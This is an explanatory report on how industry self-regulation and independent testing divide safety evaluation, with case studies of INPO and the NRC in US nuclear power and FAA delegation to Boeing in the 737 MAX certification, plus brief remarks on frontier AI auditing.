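# How industry self-regulation and independent testing bodies share safety evaluation

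## What are the jobs in safety evaluation, and who can do them?

Safety evaluation means finding out whether a product, installation or company is safe enough, and acting on the answer. Few industries leave all of it to one organisation. Manufacturers check their own work, trade bodies write rules, private laboratories measure samples for a fee, and government agencies step in when people get hurt or, in some industries, well before. Industry self-regulation is the part that companies do themselves, alone or through a body they run or fund. Independent testing is the part that outsiders do, which may be businesses, non-profit institutes or the state. Nuclear power, aviation, medical devices, household goods, cars and finance each divide the work differently.

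AI has no settled mix of self-regulation and independent testing yet. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, covers proposals ranging from audits of particular uses, to private bodies that would certify models, to a government office that would approve AI systems before release. All of these are called third-party assessment, but the work and the people who would do it differ considerably.

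Older industries have a more exact vocabulary. Most of it comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish joint standards. *Conformity assessment* (2020), also known as ISO/IEC 17000, defines the basic terms. "Conformity assessment" means showing that something meets stated requirements.

### Six jobs

The first job is to set the standard, which means writing down what the product must do and usually how to test it. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe two kinds of standard. A performance standard for a water pipe gives the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the manufacturer. A design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge and diameter, so a manufacturer cannot use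 stainless steel even if it would work better. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible. They also warn that a standard can leave out a hazard. If a standard for coffee pots covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element, a pot could pass every test and still start a fire.

Testing means measuring one or more characteristics of the product by a set procedure. It yields a report, and the report is evidence for a decision that somebody still has to take. (Inspection is a close relative that leans more on professional judgement. Its findings generally hold only for the items that the inspector saw, or for the batch they came from.)

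A body certifies a product by reviewing the evidence, deciding that the product meets the standard, and putting that decision in writing. ISO/IEC reserves the word "certification" for statements by an outsider and calls a manufacturer's statement about its own product a "declaration". Neither is in itself a legal guarantee. According to Carnahan and Phelps, declarations are usually used where a faulty product would do little harm, or where the authorities can punish the seller and pull the product from the market afterwards.

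An accreditation body examines a laboratory or certifier and formally confirms that it is competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

After a product is released, somebody has to keep checking it, which the trade calls surveillance. The certifier examined only a few samples at one moment, and factories change suppliers, so many certification programmes repeat some of the checks for as long as the certificate runs. For radio transmitters, according to Carnahan and Phelps, American rules require private certifiers to take samples from the supplier or the market, check them, and send the Federal Communications Commission a yearly report that includes the failures.

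The last job is enforcement, where private bodies have fairly limited powers. A certifier can suspend or withdraw its own certificate, and an industry body can discipline its members, but criminal penalties and compulsory recalls require legal authority. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent laboratories to test children's products, but even for these it also relies on fines, prosecutions, import checks and a recall system.

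### First, second and third parties

A first-party check is carried out by the maker. A second-party check is carried out by someone with a user's interest in the product, usually the buyer. A third-party check is carried out by someone who is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product.

These definitions turn on control. If a manufacturer hires a consultant and controls the work, ISO/IEC still counts the result as a first-party check, whatever the letterhead. They do not turn on money. A laboratory that the manufacturer picks and pays is a third party as long as the manufacturer does not control it, which leaves a good deal of room for influence that falls short of control. (ISO/IEC also lists regulators among the second parties, because they represent users. Most people would put them in a class of their own, and it is simpler to do so.)

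Independence and impartiality also differ. Independence is freedom from someone else's control, while impartiality is objectivity about the outcome. An in-house engineer, who is not independent, can still be impartial, and an independent laboratory can lose its impartiality if it is anxious about next year's contract.

### Tests, audits and licences

People use these words loosely, and it causes real confusion about what an examiner has found out.

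A test measures what a particular item does, such as how hot a heater's grille gets after an hour under a towel. An audit checks whether a company does what it says it does, or what a standard requires. The auditor reads records, interviews staff and watches people work. ISO/IEC puts the criteria first because an auditor needs them to know what information to collect. Tests and audits miss different things, since an audit can miss a bad heater if the company keeps immaculate records, and a test can miss a company's carelessness if the sample it sends to the laboratory happens to be good.

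A licence is permission to proceed. An authority with legal power grants it, may attach conditions, and can revoke it. Test reports and audits usually inform the decision but cannot settle it, because someone also has to judge how much risk is acceptable, which a laboratory cannot measure.

### The kinds of body

| Kind of body | Jobs it usually does | Where its money and authority come from |
|---|---|---|
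| A company's own safety staff | Testing; declaring that the product conforms; following up complaints | The company |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Setting rules for its members, checking that they follow them, sometimes punishing them | Members' fees; a membership agreement, sometimes with a law behind it |
| Commercial laboratory | Testing | Customers' fees |
| Certification body | Certifying; surveillance | Fees from the companies it certifies |
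| Accreditation body | Accrediting laboratories and certifiers | Fees from the bodies it accredits; authority generally from government |
| Non-profit institute | Testing and research, often with published results | Varies: grants, subscriptions, an industry with a stake in safety |
| Regulator | Setting legal requirements, licensing, enforcing; sometimes testing | Taxes or levies; the law |

Organisations often fit more than one row. Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on many American appliances, developed by writing standards, testing products against them and certifying the results. Trade associations and governments also run certification programmes. A trade association is a self-regulatory organisation if it sets rules for its members and checks that they comply, but not if it only lobbies for them.

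### What ISO/IEC asks of the examiners

Three ISO standards cover the private side of this system. ISO only writes the standards, and its *Conformity assessment* refers companies that want a certificate to outside certifiers.

Laboratories work to the standard ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017). A laboratory must specify the education, training and experience each job needs, make sure its staff have them, and keep its equipment and rooms fit for the measurements it makes. It must keep checking for threats to its impartiality, including threats from its owners and its finances, and be able to show how it removes or reduces them. It must keep what it learns, including its results, confidential unless the customer publishes the information or agrees to its release. If the law forces a disclosure, the laboratory must normally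 tell the customer what it disclosed.

An accredited laboratory need not be independent of the company whose products it tests. ISO's brochure on the standard recommends it to laboratories of every type, including those that industry owns and operates. A manufacturer's in-house laboratory can earn accreditation, so a reader who sees "accredited laboratory" on a report should still check whose laboratory it was.

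The standard for product certifiers, ISO/IEC 17065 (ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment*, 2012), sets stricter rules on independence from the product. A certifier may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain the products it certifies, or sell its clients advice on doing so. The client must sign a binding agreement to give the certifier access to its sites and records, log complaints, and promptly report any change that might affect the certificate. The certifier's staff who make the final decision must be independent of the evaluation, according to In Compliance Magazine's *ISO/IEC 17065*.

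The certifier also needs a panel with balanced membership to watch over its impartiality. For example, A2LA, an American accreditor, says the panel can review and object to a certifier's practice of offering faster decisions for an "expedite fee". If the managers ignore the panel, it may report to the authorities or the accreditor. According to In Compliance Magazine, the standard's drafters gave up on complete independence because businesses are too closely connected to one another, and instead asked certifiers to manage their conflicts of interest. A new edition of the standard is close. DIN's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the German version of the final draft, was open for comment until 28 October 2026.

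Accreditors work to ISO/IEC 17011, or ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2017). They must be independent of the bodies they examine and of those bodies' clients. Besides reading files, they can watch a laboratory at work, compare its results with those of other laboratories on similar items, and visit unannounced. They can suspend, narrow or withdraw an accreditation. An accredited laboratory or certifier must not imply that the accreditor has approved a product, since accreditation applies only to the laboratory or certifier itself. Accreditors are themselves evaluated against ISO/IEC 17011, mostly by other accreditors, and In Compliance Magazine reports that regulators often sit in.

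The manufacturer pays the laboratory and the certifier, and they pay the accreditor. A second gap probably gets less attention than these fees. All three standards concern the competence and conduct of the examiners, so they cannot make up for a poor product standard. An accredited laboratory that worked to the coffee-pot standard above would measure the cord carefully, but this would not fix the standard's flaws.

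### Four questions, asked of a heater

Most of what matters in any of these arrangements is who chooses the examiner, who pays, who sees the result, and who can stop the product. A hypothetical electric heater shows how these can vary.

A small company designs the heater to a published standard, and its engineers test prototypes in their own workshop. At this stage the company itself picks the testers, pays them, reads the results and decides whether to carry on.

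The company also wants a certificate, because the large shops will not stock a heater without one. It compares quotes and sends samples to an outside laboratory for a trial run. A technician covers the heater with a towel, and the safety cut-out trips too late. The laboratory reports the failure to the company and, because of the confidentiality rules in ISO/IEC 17025, to hardly anyone else. Under those rules, it could not warn another laboratory if the company took the heater there instead. The company fits a better cut-out and gets its certificate. The certifier had some power to stop the heater by refusing its mark, but only because the shops insist on one.

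Sometimes the law requires independent testing. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires products in workplaces to meet safety requirements, and it recognises private laboratories to test them. Carnahan and Phelps report that it holds these laboratories to both ISO/IEC 17025 and ISO/IEC 17065, adds its own policies, and keeps auditing them. A company that makes a heater for offices therefore still chooses and pays its laboratory, but from a list that the government controls.

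Two years later the factory switches to a cheaper cut-out without telling the certifier, which breaks their agreement. Heaters begin to scorch carpets. Customers complain to the company, but the certifier sees the complaints log only when it asks, so the company once again knows more than anybody else. Then the certifier buys a heater from a shop for a routine check, finds the fault and suspends the certificate, and shops stop ordering. The certifier has no power over the heaters already in people's homes. Only a regulator, which chooses its own investigators and pays them from public money, can order a recall and tell the public why.

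A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the current limit of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the cut-off at one year behind the state of the art. The four questions apply to a frontier model just as they do to the heater, because developers who show outsiders non-public information can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what can be published (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). A model also changes more often than a heater, through updates to the model itself and to the software around it, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

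## How does the nuclear industry inspect itself, and what does the regulator keep?

Two outside bodies inspect American nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to shut. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a non-profit body in Atlanta that the electricity companies run and pay for. INPO is a self-regulatory organisation in the full sense, since it writes standards for its members, inspects their plants and puts pressure on the ones that fall short. People who think a dangerous industry can police itself often cite INPO, so it matters how much INPO achieves on its own and how much depends on the NRC.

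### Why the utilities founded INPO

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there made the same mistake. They avoided a meltdown because the reactor was at low power and somebody noticed the valve, but the warning from that incident never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

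President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in October 1979. It blamed people and organisations more than equipment, and it criticised both the industry and the NRC for treating compliance with the rules as the same thing as safety. It urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities were already planning a body to do this, and they founded INPO before the end of the year.

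Nuclear companies also had a commercial reason to inspect themselves. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked at nuclear power as a possible model for the oil industry, argued that neither the public nor the government would let such businesses operate if they had many accidents. By the commission's account, one company's accident at Three Mile Island kept the whole American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades.

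The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes itself in a January 2025 chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Its members are the 22 companies licensed to build or run commercial reactors, and their dues cover most of its budget of about $110 million. Chief executives of member companies sit on the board, and 10 to 15 outsiders advise it. About a third of the technical staff are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected to borrow about 650 more people for short assignments in 2025.

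INPO is hard to classify as a first, second or third party because a plant does not control the team that inspects it, but its owner helps govern INPO along with the other owners. The inspectors borrowed from other plants know the work intimately. They may be franker or gentler because staff from the plant they are inspecting may one day inspect theirs.

INPO does not lobby for nuclear power because it thinks this could damage its credibility. In the oil industry, by contrast, the American Petroleum Institute both wrote the drilling standards and was the industry's chief lobbyist. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that the institute's lobbying had compromised its standard-setting. One industry representative told the commission that the standards had sunk to a "lowest common denominator" that almost any operator could meet.

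### A plant evaluation, step by step

INPO evaluates plants against "performance objectives and criteria", which it writes with its members and which often exceed legal requirements. It visits each plant about every two years. Since 2021 it has alternated full reviews with smaller visits, which it calls continuum site visits.

Before the team arrives, INPO staff study the plant's data and try to watch the plant during a refuelling shutdown or another busy period, when weaknesses are easier to see. A full review then brings 18 to 25 experienced people to the site. At Nine Mile Point in New York State, 20 evaluators stayed for two weeks and followed jobs from every group on the site, according to IBEW Local 97 (2021), a union branch there. INPO has also tried other timetables. Utilities Service Alliance's *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019) describes one in which the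 team spent a week at the plant and a week in Atlanta reviewing material and drafting, before a smaller group returned to validate the findings.

The evaluators cover areas including operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry, radiation protection, training and fire protection. They put control-room crews through simulated emergencies. They also look at issues that span departments, such as whether managers act on problems that staff report.

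At the end, the team meets the utility's chief executive to present its findings and discuss the plant's safety culture. It often adds comments about what might go wrong, which INPO itself calls subjective and intuitive. A government inspector would find it hard to put such a hunch into a legal finding. At Nine Mile Point, the preliminary results were five strengths and two areas for improvement, and the written report was due about a month later.

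The plant also gets a numerical grade. IBEW Local 97 described a scale of 1 to 4, with 1 for a top-performing plant, and said that Nine Mile Point had a 2, with hopes of raising it to a 1. Most older descriptions also use four grades, but INPO's chapter in the NRC report gives a scale of 1 to 5.

INPO's members must not share its reports outside their own organisations, and INPO expects them to keep the reports out of lawsuits. The NRC and the industry's insurer have access on terms described below. INPO argues that plant staff talk frankly only if they trust that their words will stay private.

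The smaller visit, halfway between full reviews, has a core team of four, and INPO adds people if the plant is doing badly. Between visits, an INPO monitoring leader who covers about six plants reviews their data and sends each plant's managers a summary twice a quarter. INPO sorts plants into three levels of monitoring, and the weakest plants need a recovery plan that includes outside help.

### What gives the score force

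INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor, but the NRC can. INPO relies on that power, along with embarrassment, money and the training of plant staff.

Embarrassment works mainly on chief executives. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known study of INPO, described yearly meetings at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives the latest score of every utility, by name. Those with poor scores had to watch this alongside the people whose opinion probably mattered most to them. If a company still does not respond, INPO's chief executive can go to the company's board of directors, or the company may have to appear before INPO's board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

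INPO's evaluations have financial consequences through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own and that covers damage to their plants. NEIL's members have instructed INPO to send NEIL their evaluation reports, which it reads for anything that affects whether a plant is insurable. INPO says in the NRC report that its evaluation results affect members' insurance rates, but it doesn't say by how much. NEIL has good reason to want honest scores, because the other owners share the loss if a badly run plant is damaged. In most of the arrangements in the previous section, nobody who relied on the examiner's report stood to lose much money if it was too lenient.

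INPO comes closest to official power in training. A National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which INPO supports but does not control, examines each plant's training programmes and renews their accreditation every six years. It can put a programme on probation or withdraw accreditation. Federal rules require proper training for plant staff, and the NRC accepts accreditation as one way to meet them. A utility that lost accreditation would have to satisfy the NRC in another way.

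### What the NRC keeps

The NRC keeps the powers that require legal authority. It issues licences, writes binding rules, examines reactor operators before they may work, stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, and penalises violations. Its inspectors check compliance with federal requirements in specific areas, while INPO judges how well the plant is run overall.

A written agreement covers the overlap. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO is not legally binding, and the NRC may depart from it whenever its duties require. Under its terms:

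- NRC inspectors may read INPO's evaluation reports at the plant, and NRC managers may read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta.
- An NRC observer may join an INPO evaluation if the host utility agrees, but normally not in the observer's own region.
- The NRC tries to avoid inspections that duplicate INPO's.
- The NRC pursues INPO's findings itself only for significant safety problems where it has no other reasonable alternative.
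- The NRC nominates outsiders to the accrediting board, with full votes, and its staff may watch the board's meetings but not its private deliberations.

A 2013 agreement replaced this one. INPO describes similar provisions for observers and shared data, and the NRC still uses operating data that INPO collects from the plants.

If INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the utility first so that the utility can report itself. If the utility does not, INPO makes sure the NRC hears of it. Under the 2007 agreement, the NRC treats violations found through an INPO evaluation as identified by the company itself, and generally responds more mildly. This gives companies a reason to be open with INPO. It also means that, unless a problem is serious, the NRC leaves the correction of INPO's findings to a private system that the public cannot see.

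### Hostages of each other

Rees's title gives his explanation of why competitors accept this arrangement. Voters and politicians don't distinguish much between reactor owners, so a serious accident at the worst plant threatens the best ones too. Each company therefore has a selfish reason to care how the others run their reactors, and to accept inspection if the others do. The oil spill commission reached the same view of the oil industry, writing in a passage quoted by the Oil & Gas Journal that the industry's reputation and perhaps its viability "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". It is much less clear whether AI companies share a fate in this way.

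Rees's main evidence is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In December 1985, an INPO study found that the company's performance was still declining, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local group critical of nuclear power. The following month Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to the company's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". According to Three Mile Island Alert, INPO had found 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how staff did their jobs, and Pate feared that poor radiation controls could let contamination spread off the site. He predicted that nothing would improve until the chairman acted.

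Little improved at Peach Bottom. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988 INPO issued a second, harsher report, calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and the company's president resigned on 3 February (Three Mile Island Alert, 2019).

Rees took this as proof that the industry could force out a failing management, and the second report does seem to have done that. But the dates also support a less flattering reading, that INPO could find the problem but got its way only after the NRC had closed the plant. INPO had the right diagnosis about fifteen months before the shutdown, but the company was able to ignore it, and people living nearby had no right to know what INPO had found. By the time of the second report, the idle reactors were costing the company a great deal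 of money and INPO's criticism was public.

Rees thought that INPO needed the NRC behind it. Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the oil spill commission, also said that a similar body for oil would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

### Davis-Besse, secrecy and the safety record

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the site of the unheeded 1977 warning, found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of metal. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, never meant to hold the pressure by itself, still contained the coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years, and filters inside the building had repeatedly clogged with rust-coloured deposits.

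INPO's evaluators had visited during those years, and the NRC had inspectors stationed at the plant, but neither stopped it. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had let the reactor run past the shutdown date its own staff had wanted, largely to spare the owner the expense. Both halves of the system failed, and the failure counts against the hostages argument. Every other utility had an interest in that lid, but they could not act on a problem nobody knew about. INPO started special review visits in 2003 after what it calls "several notable events" of leakage and corrosion. It names no plant in the NRC report, but the description fits Davis-Besse.

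Secrecy makes it hard to learn how often INPO misses problems. Because its scores are private, outsiders generally cannot check whether plants with a 1 go on to have fewer incidents than plants with a 3, the obvious test of whether the scores mean anything. Tom Walsh, co-chair of the citizens' group Retire Nine Mile One, complained to the NRC that an industry group had become the industry's watchdog and was eliminating the public scrutiny that the law guaranteed. INPO may well be right, though, that publication would make plant staff less candid.

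The public figures look good. INPO reports that the median plant can supply over 93 per cent of its maximum output, that radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows, and that far fewer plants now get low scores. It credits the industry's commitment, with INPO's support, to going beyond what regulation requires. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), more cautiously attributes the record to many contributors, including the operators, INPO and the NRC.

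Probably no one can separate INPO's effect on safety from the NRC's. Every American plant has had both since 1979, so there are no plants with only one to compare. Over the same decades the NRC tightened its rules, companies merged into larger fleets with more experience, and some of the weakest plants closed. High output is also an unreliable measure of safety, because a plant that delays a shutdown for a corrosion inspection can keep its output high for a while.

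INPO's examples of its own success may also partly reflect chance. In 2016 it noticed more operator errors across the industry, made over 20 special visits in the next two years, and then saw an improvement. The visits may have worked, but if INPO steps in whenever a figure is unusually bad, the figure will often improve afterwards by chance alone. Emergency reactor shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years at record lows, and some rise would be expected by chance after figures that low.

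### Peer review outside the United States

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does similar work internationally. Operators founded it in 1989, after the Chernobyl accident, and its members run about 460 reactors in more than 30 countries. INPO runs one of its four regional centres, and INPO's full evaluations of American plants also count as WANO peer reviews. Outside the United States, WANO has less backing because its members answer to many different regulators, some of them weak, and have no common insurer that reads every report.

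By 2010 WANO had reviewed every commercial nuclear plant in the world at least once. In March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, whose owner had planned for less than 6 metres, and three reactors melted down. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how people ran their plants and had largely accepted the design without examining it, so a team could have found the operators competent and the paperwork in order without checking the height of the sea defences. After the accident, WANO extended its reviews to emergency preparedness, severe accidents and some aspects of design, and made them more frequent.

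The regulator failed too. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power, and an inquiry by the Japanese parliament found collusion between regulators and the company. Peer review did not make up for the lack of a strong regulator.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has since reduced its share of inspection work in the United States. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed it to make inspections more efficient, and an executive order of May 2025 directed it to cut "unnecessary burdens". NRC's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), a report to Congress, notes that the industry had submitted more than 40 recommendations and that nearly all of them matched what NRC staff were suggesting. Inspectors had already begun to check the minimum number of items that each procedure allows, instead of aiming for a middle figure.

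The larger cuts came in March 2026. The NRC (2026) announced an estimated 38 per cent reduction in routine inspection hours at each plant, and gave consistently strong performance as a reason. It kept the minimum of two resident inspectors. (Filling those posts has been a problem: seven resident offices fell below 90 per cent staffing in 2025, according to the NRC, although that was better than in earlier years.)

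Some of the cuts affect the most in-depth inspections. NRC staff had proposed a single 175-hour engineering inspection every year. The commissioners made it every three years, or about 58 hours a year by the NRC's figures. The team that checks whether a plant finds and fixes its own problems will shrink from four people to two and visit every three years instead of every two. Morgan Lewis notes that this inspection procedure had produced more findings than any other.

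Until now, the NRC has run the security drills in which a mock force attacks a plant to test its guards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will stop running them by 2028, after which the plants will run the drills and the NRC will watch. In the previous section's terms, the drills will then be first-party tests.

None of this formally gives INPO new duties, and the NRC still licenses plants and can shut them down. But with fewer NRC inspection hours, plants depend more on their own checks and on INPO's. INPO has also been doing less at strong plants. Its 2021 redesign, with the small visits between full reviews, was partly meant to reduce the burden on them. The NRC and INPO both justify doing less at these plants by citing much the same good record.

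It will be hard to tell whether this was wise, because serious accidents are so rare that several years without one would prove little. The NRC has also changed its threshold for recording minor problems, so it will record fewer findings even if the plants don't change. The commissioners have asked for a review of the new engineering inspections after 24 months. They have also decided that most future changes to the inspection programme no longer need their vote, and staff may announce these changes in internal notes that the NRC does not always publish.

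## Who certifies an aircraft when the manufacturer's own engineers do the checking?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every airliner design before airlines can fly it, but it lets employees of Boeing and other manufacturers make many of the necessary findings on its behalf. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have separate inspectors from the government and the industry. The FAA's arrangement is called delegation, in which a regulator hands over part of its own checking and supervises the people who do it. In the first section's terms, these are first-party checks, but they carry government authority.

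The FAA issues three main approvals: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. The difference matters because Boeing's worst failure was in the design of an aircraft, while the authority it lost and regained between 2019 and 2026 was to certify finished aircraft.

### Why the FAA delegates

Delegation is older than the FAA, which dates from 1958, and most aviation regulators use it, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned the review, and a former head of the US accident investigation board chaired its team of 28 specialists, who came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

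The main argument for delegation is capacity. Certifying an airliner takes years and involves dozens of engineering specialities, and the people who know a new system best usually work for the company that designed it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that private designees did more than 90 per cent of the FAA's certification work. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all of it in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He was defending his agency, but even a much smaller number of employees would be hard to recruit.

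In the older form of delegation, the FAA appoints an individual engineer with the right experience as a designated engineering representative, who may approve technical data in a particular field, such as structures or engines. The manufacturer pays the engineer, as an employee or a consultant, but the engineer deals directly with the FAA staff who supervise the appointment.

The newer form, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from a 2005 rule, and Boeing has had one since 2009. The FAA authorises the company, and a unit inside the company makes findings for the agency. The FAA (2026) calls Boeing's unit "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". Its members therefore have a legal role that an AI company's internal safety team lacks. But Boeing employs them, and in the 737 MAX years it also selected them. An engineer with a difficult compliance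 question had to try to settle it inside the unit before going to the FAA.

The unit had about 1,500 people at the time of the review. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and also had to do the certification work that the FAA had kept. That left about two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the job.

### From application to type certificate

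The 737 MAX shows how the work divides. Boeing applied for approval on 30 June 2012 and got it on 8 March 2017.

1. **The rules.** The FAA decides which regulations the design must meet. Because the MAX was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, Boeing could keep some older rules for parts that it had not changed, and for changed parts where the newest rule was impractical or would add little safety.
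2. **Disputed points.** The FAA and the company record questions about the rules, and about how to show compliance, in "issue papers". The FAA must close all of them before it grants a certificate.
3. **The certification plans.** The company writes down how it will show that each part of the aircraft complies, for example by calculation or flight test. The FAA may accept the plans itself or let the unit do so. It handed over about 40 per cent of the MAX plans at the start and more later, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought unusual.
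4. **The evidence.** Boeing's engineers work out what could fail, how bad each failure would be and how likely it is. Unit members judge whether the delegated parts comply, and FAA engineers judge the rest.
5. **Official flight tests.** The FAA authorises these once it has enough evidence that the aircraft is ready. Its own pilots fly some of them.
6. **Pilot training.** A separate FAA board decides what training pilots need for the new version.
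7. **The certificate.** The FAA issues it, and does not delegate this step.

The FAA handles the beginning and end of certification itself. In between, it relies on the manufacturer to point out what is new, because FAA engineers cannot read everything and have to choose what to review.

### How MCAS passed

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them differently on the wing. In some manoeuvres the nose tended to pitch up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The first version activated only in tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely fly, and could move the stabiliser about 0.6 degrees.

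Boeing had to consider what would happen if MCAS switched on by mistake. It assumed that pilots would stop it within four seconds, a figure from FAA guidance for test flights that allows one second to notice a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or a little over one degree in four seconds, and Boeing judged that pilots could cope with this. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure. Unlike test pilots, airline pilots don't know which fault is coming, and in NASA and FAA experiments ordinary pilots often took far longer to react.

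The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this, and the rules did not require it to.

The probability calculation was also doubtful. Boeing classed one MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant range of flight conditions. This allowed a system failure rate of one in ten thousand to meet the limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand factor came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was not a standard part of such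 a calculation.

After flight tests showed that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, two senior Boeing managers approved a more powerful MCAS in March 2016. It could now move the stabiliser repeatedly, by up to 2.5 degrees each time, about four times as far as before. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. A unit member had asked about this weakness in December 2015.

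Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the extended MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of the system, but that the information was scattered across many documents and reached separate groups of staff. Boeing's analysis of possible failures arrived just before official flight tests began, too late to influence the design, and the FAA saw only a summary that left out the important assumptions. The FAA had at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing's unit.

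Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that the system had changed, and they did not find out until after the first crash. (The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.)

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser motor. The next morning a different crew flew the same aircraft without knowing what had happened. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

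The FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots but let the MAX keep flying. In a December 2018 risk analysis, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in much the same way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

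### Pressure on the unit

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the unit members who replied said they felt "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The committee also found four cases in which unit members had, in its view, failed to represent the FAA. In 2013 one member agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system. According to the minutes of that meeting, calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". Four members knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 another member raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and bad sensor data, but Boeing did not deal with them properly and the FAA never heard about them. In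 the last case, a member knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work.

Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The staff acknowledged that not all four cases broke FAA rules. But the nonpartisan Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure, as did the FAA's own supervisory office when it interviewed unit members. The FAA (2020) later proposed $1.25 million in penalties over pressure on designees at Boeing's South Carolina plant and how Boeing had organised its unit there. Boeing settled for $1.21 million, according to the FAA.

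There was pressure inside the FAA too. In a draft survey of its safety staff, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much, and 49 per cent believed safety concerns would not be addressed. The House committee also describes FAA managers who overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, in one case over lightning protection on the 787, and having more FAA engineers would not have helped much in a case like that.

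### How much of the blame belongs to delegation?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not call for an end to delegation. It held that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved. It also pointed to the accident record: over five years, airlines worldwide had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. (In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington and killed 67 people, but the cause did not lie in the airliner's certification.)

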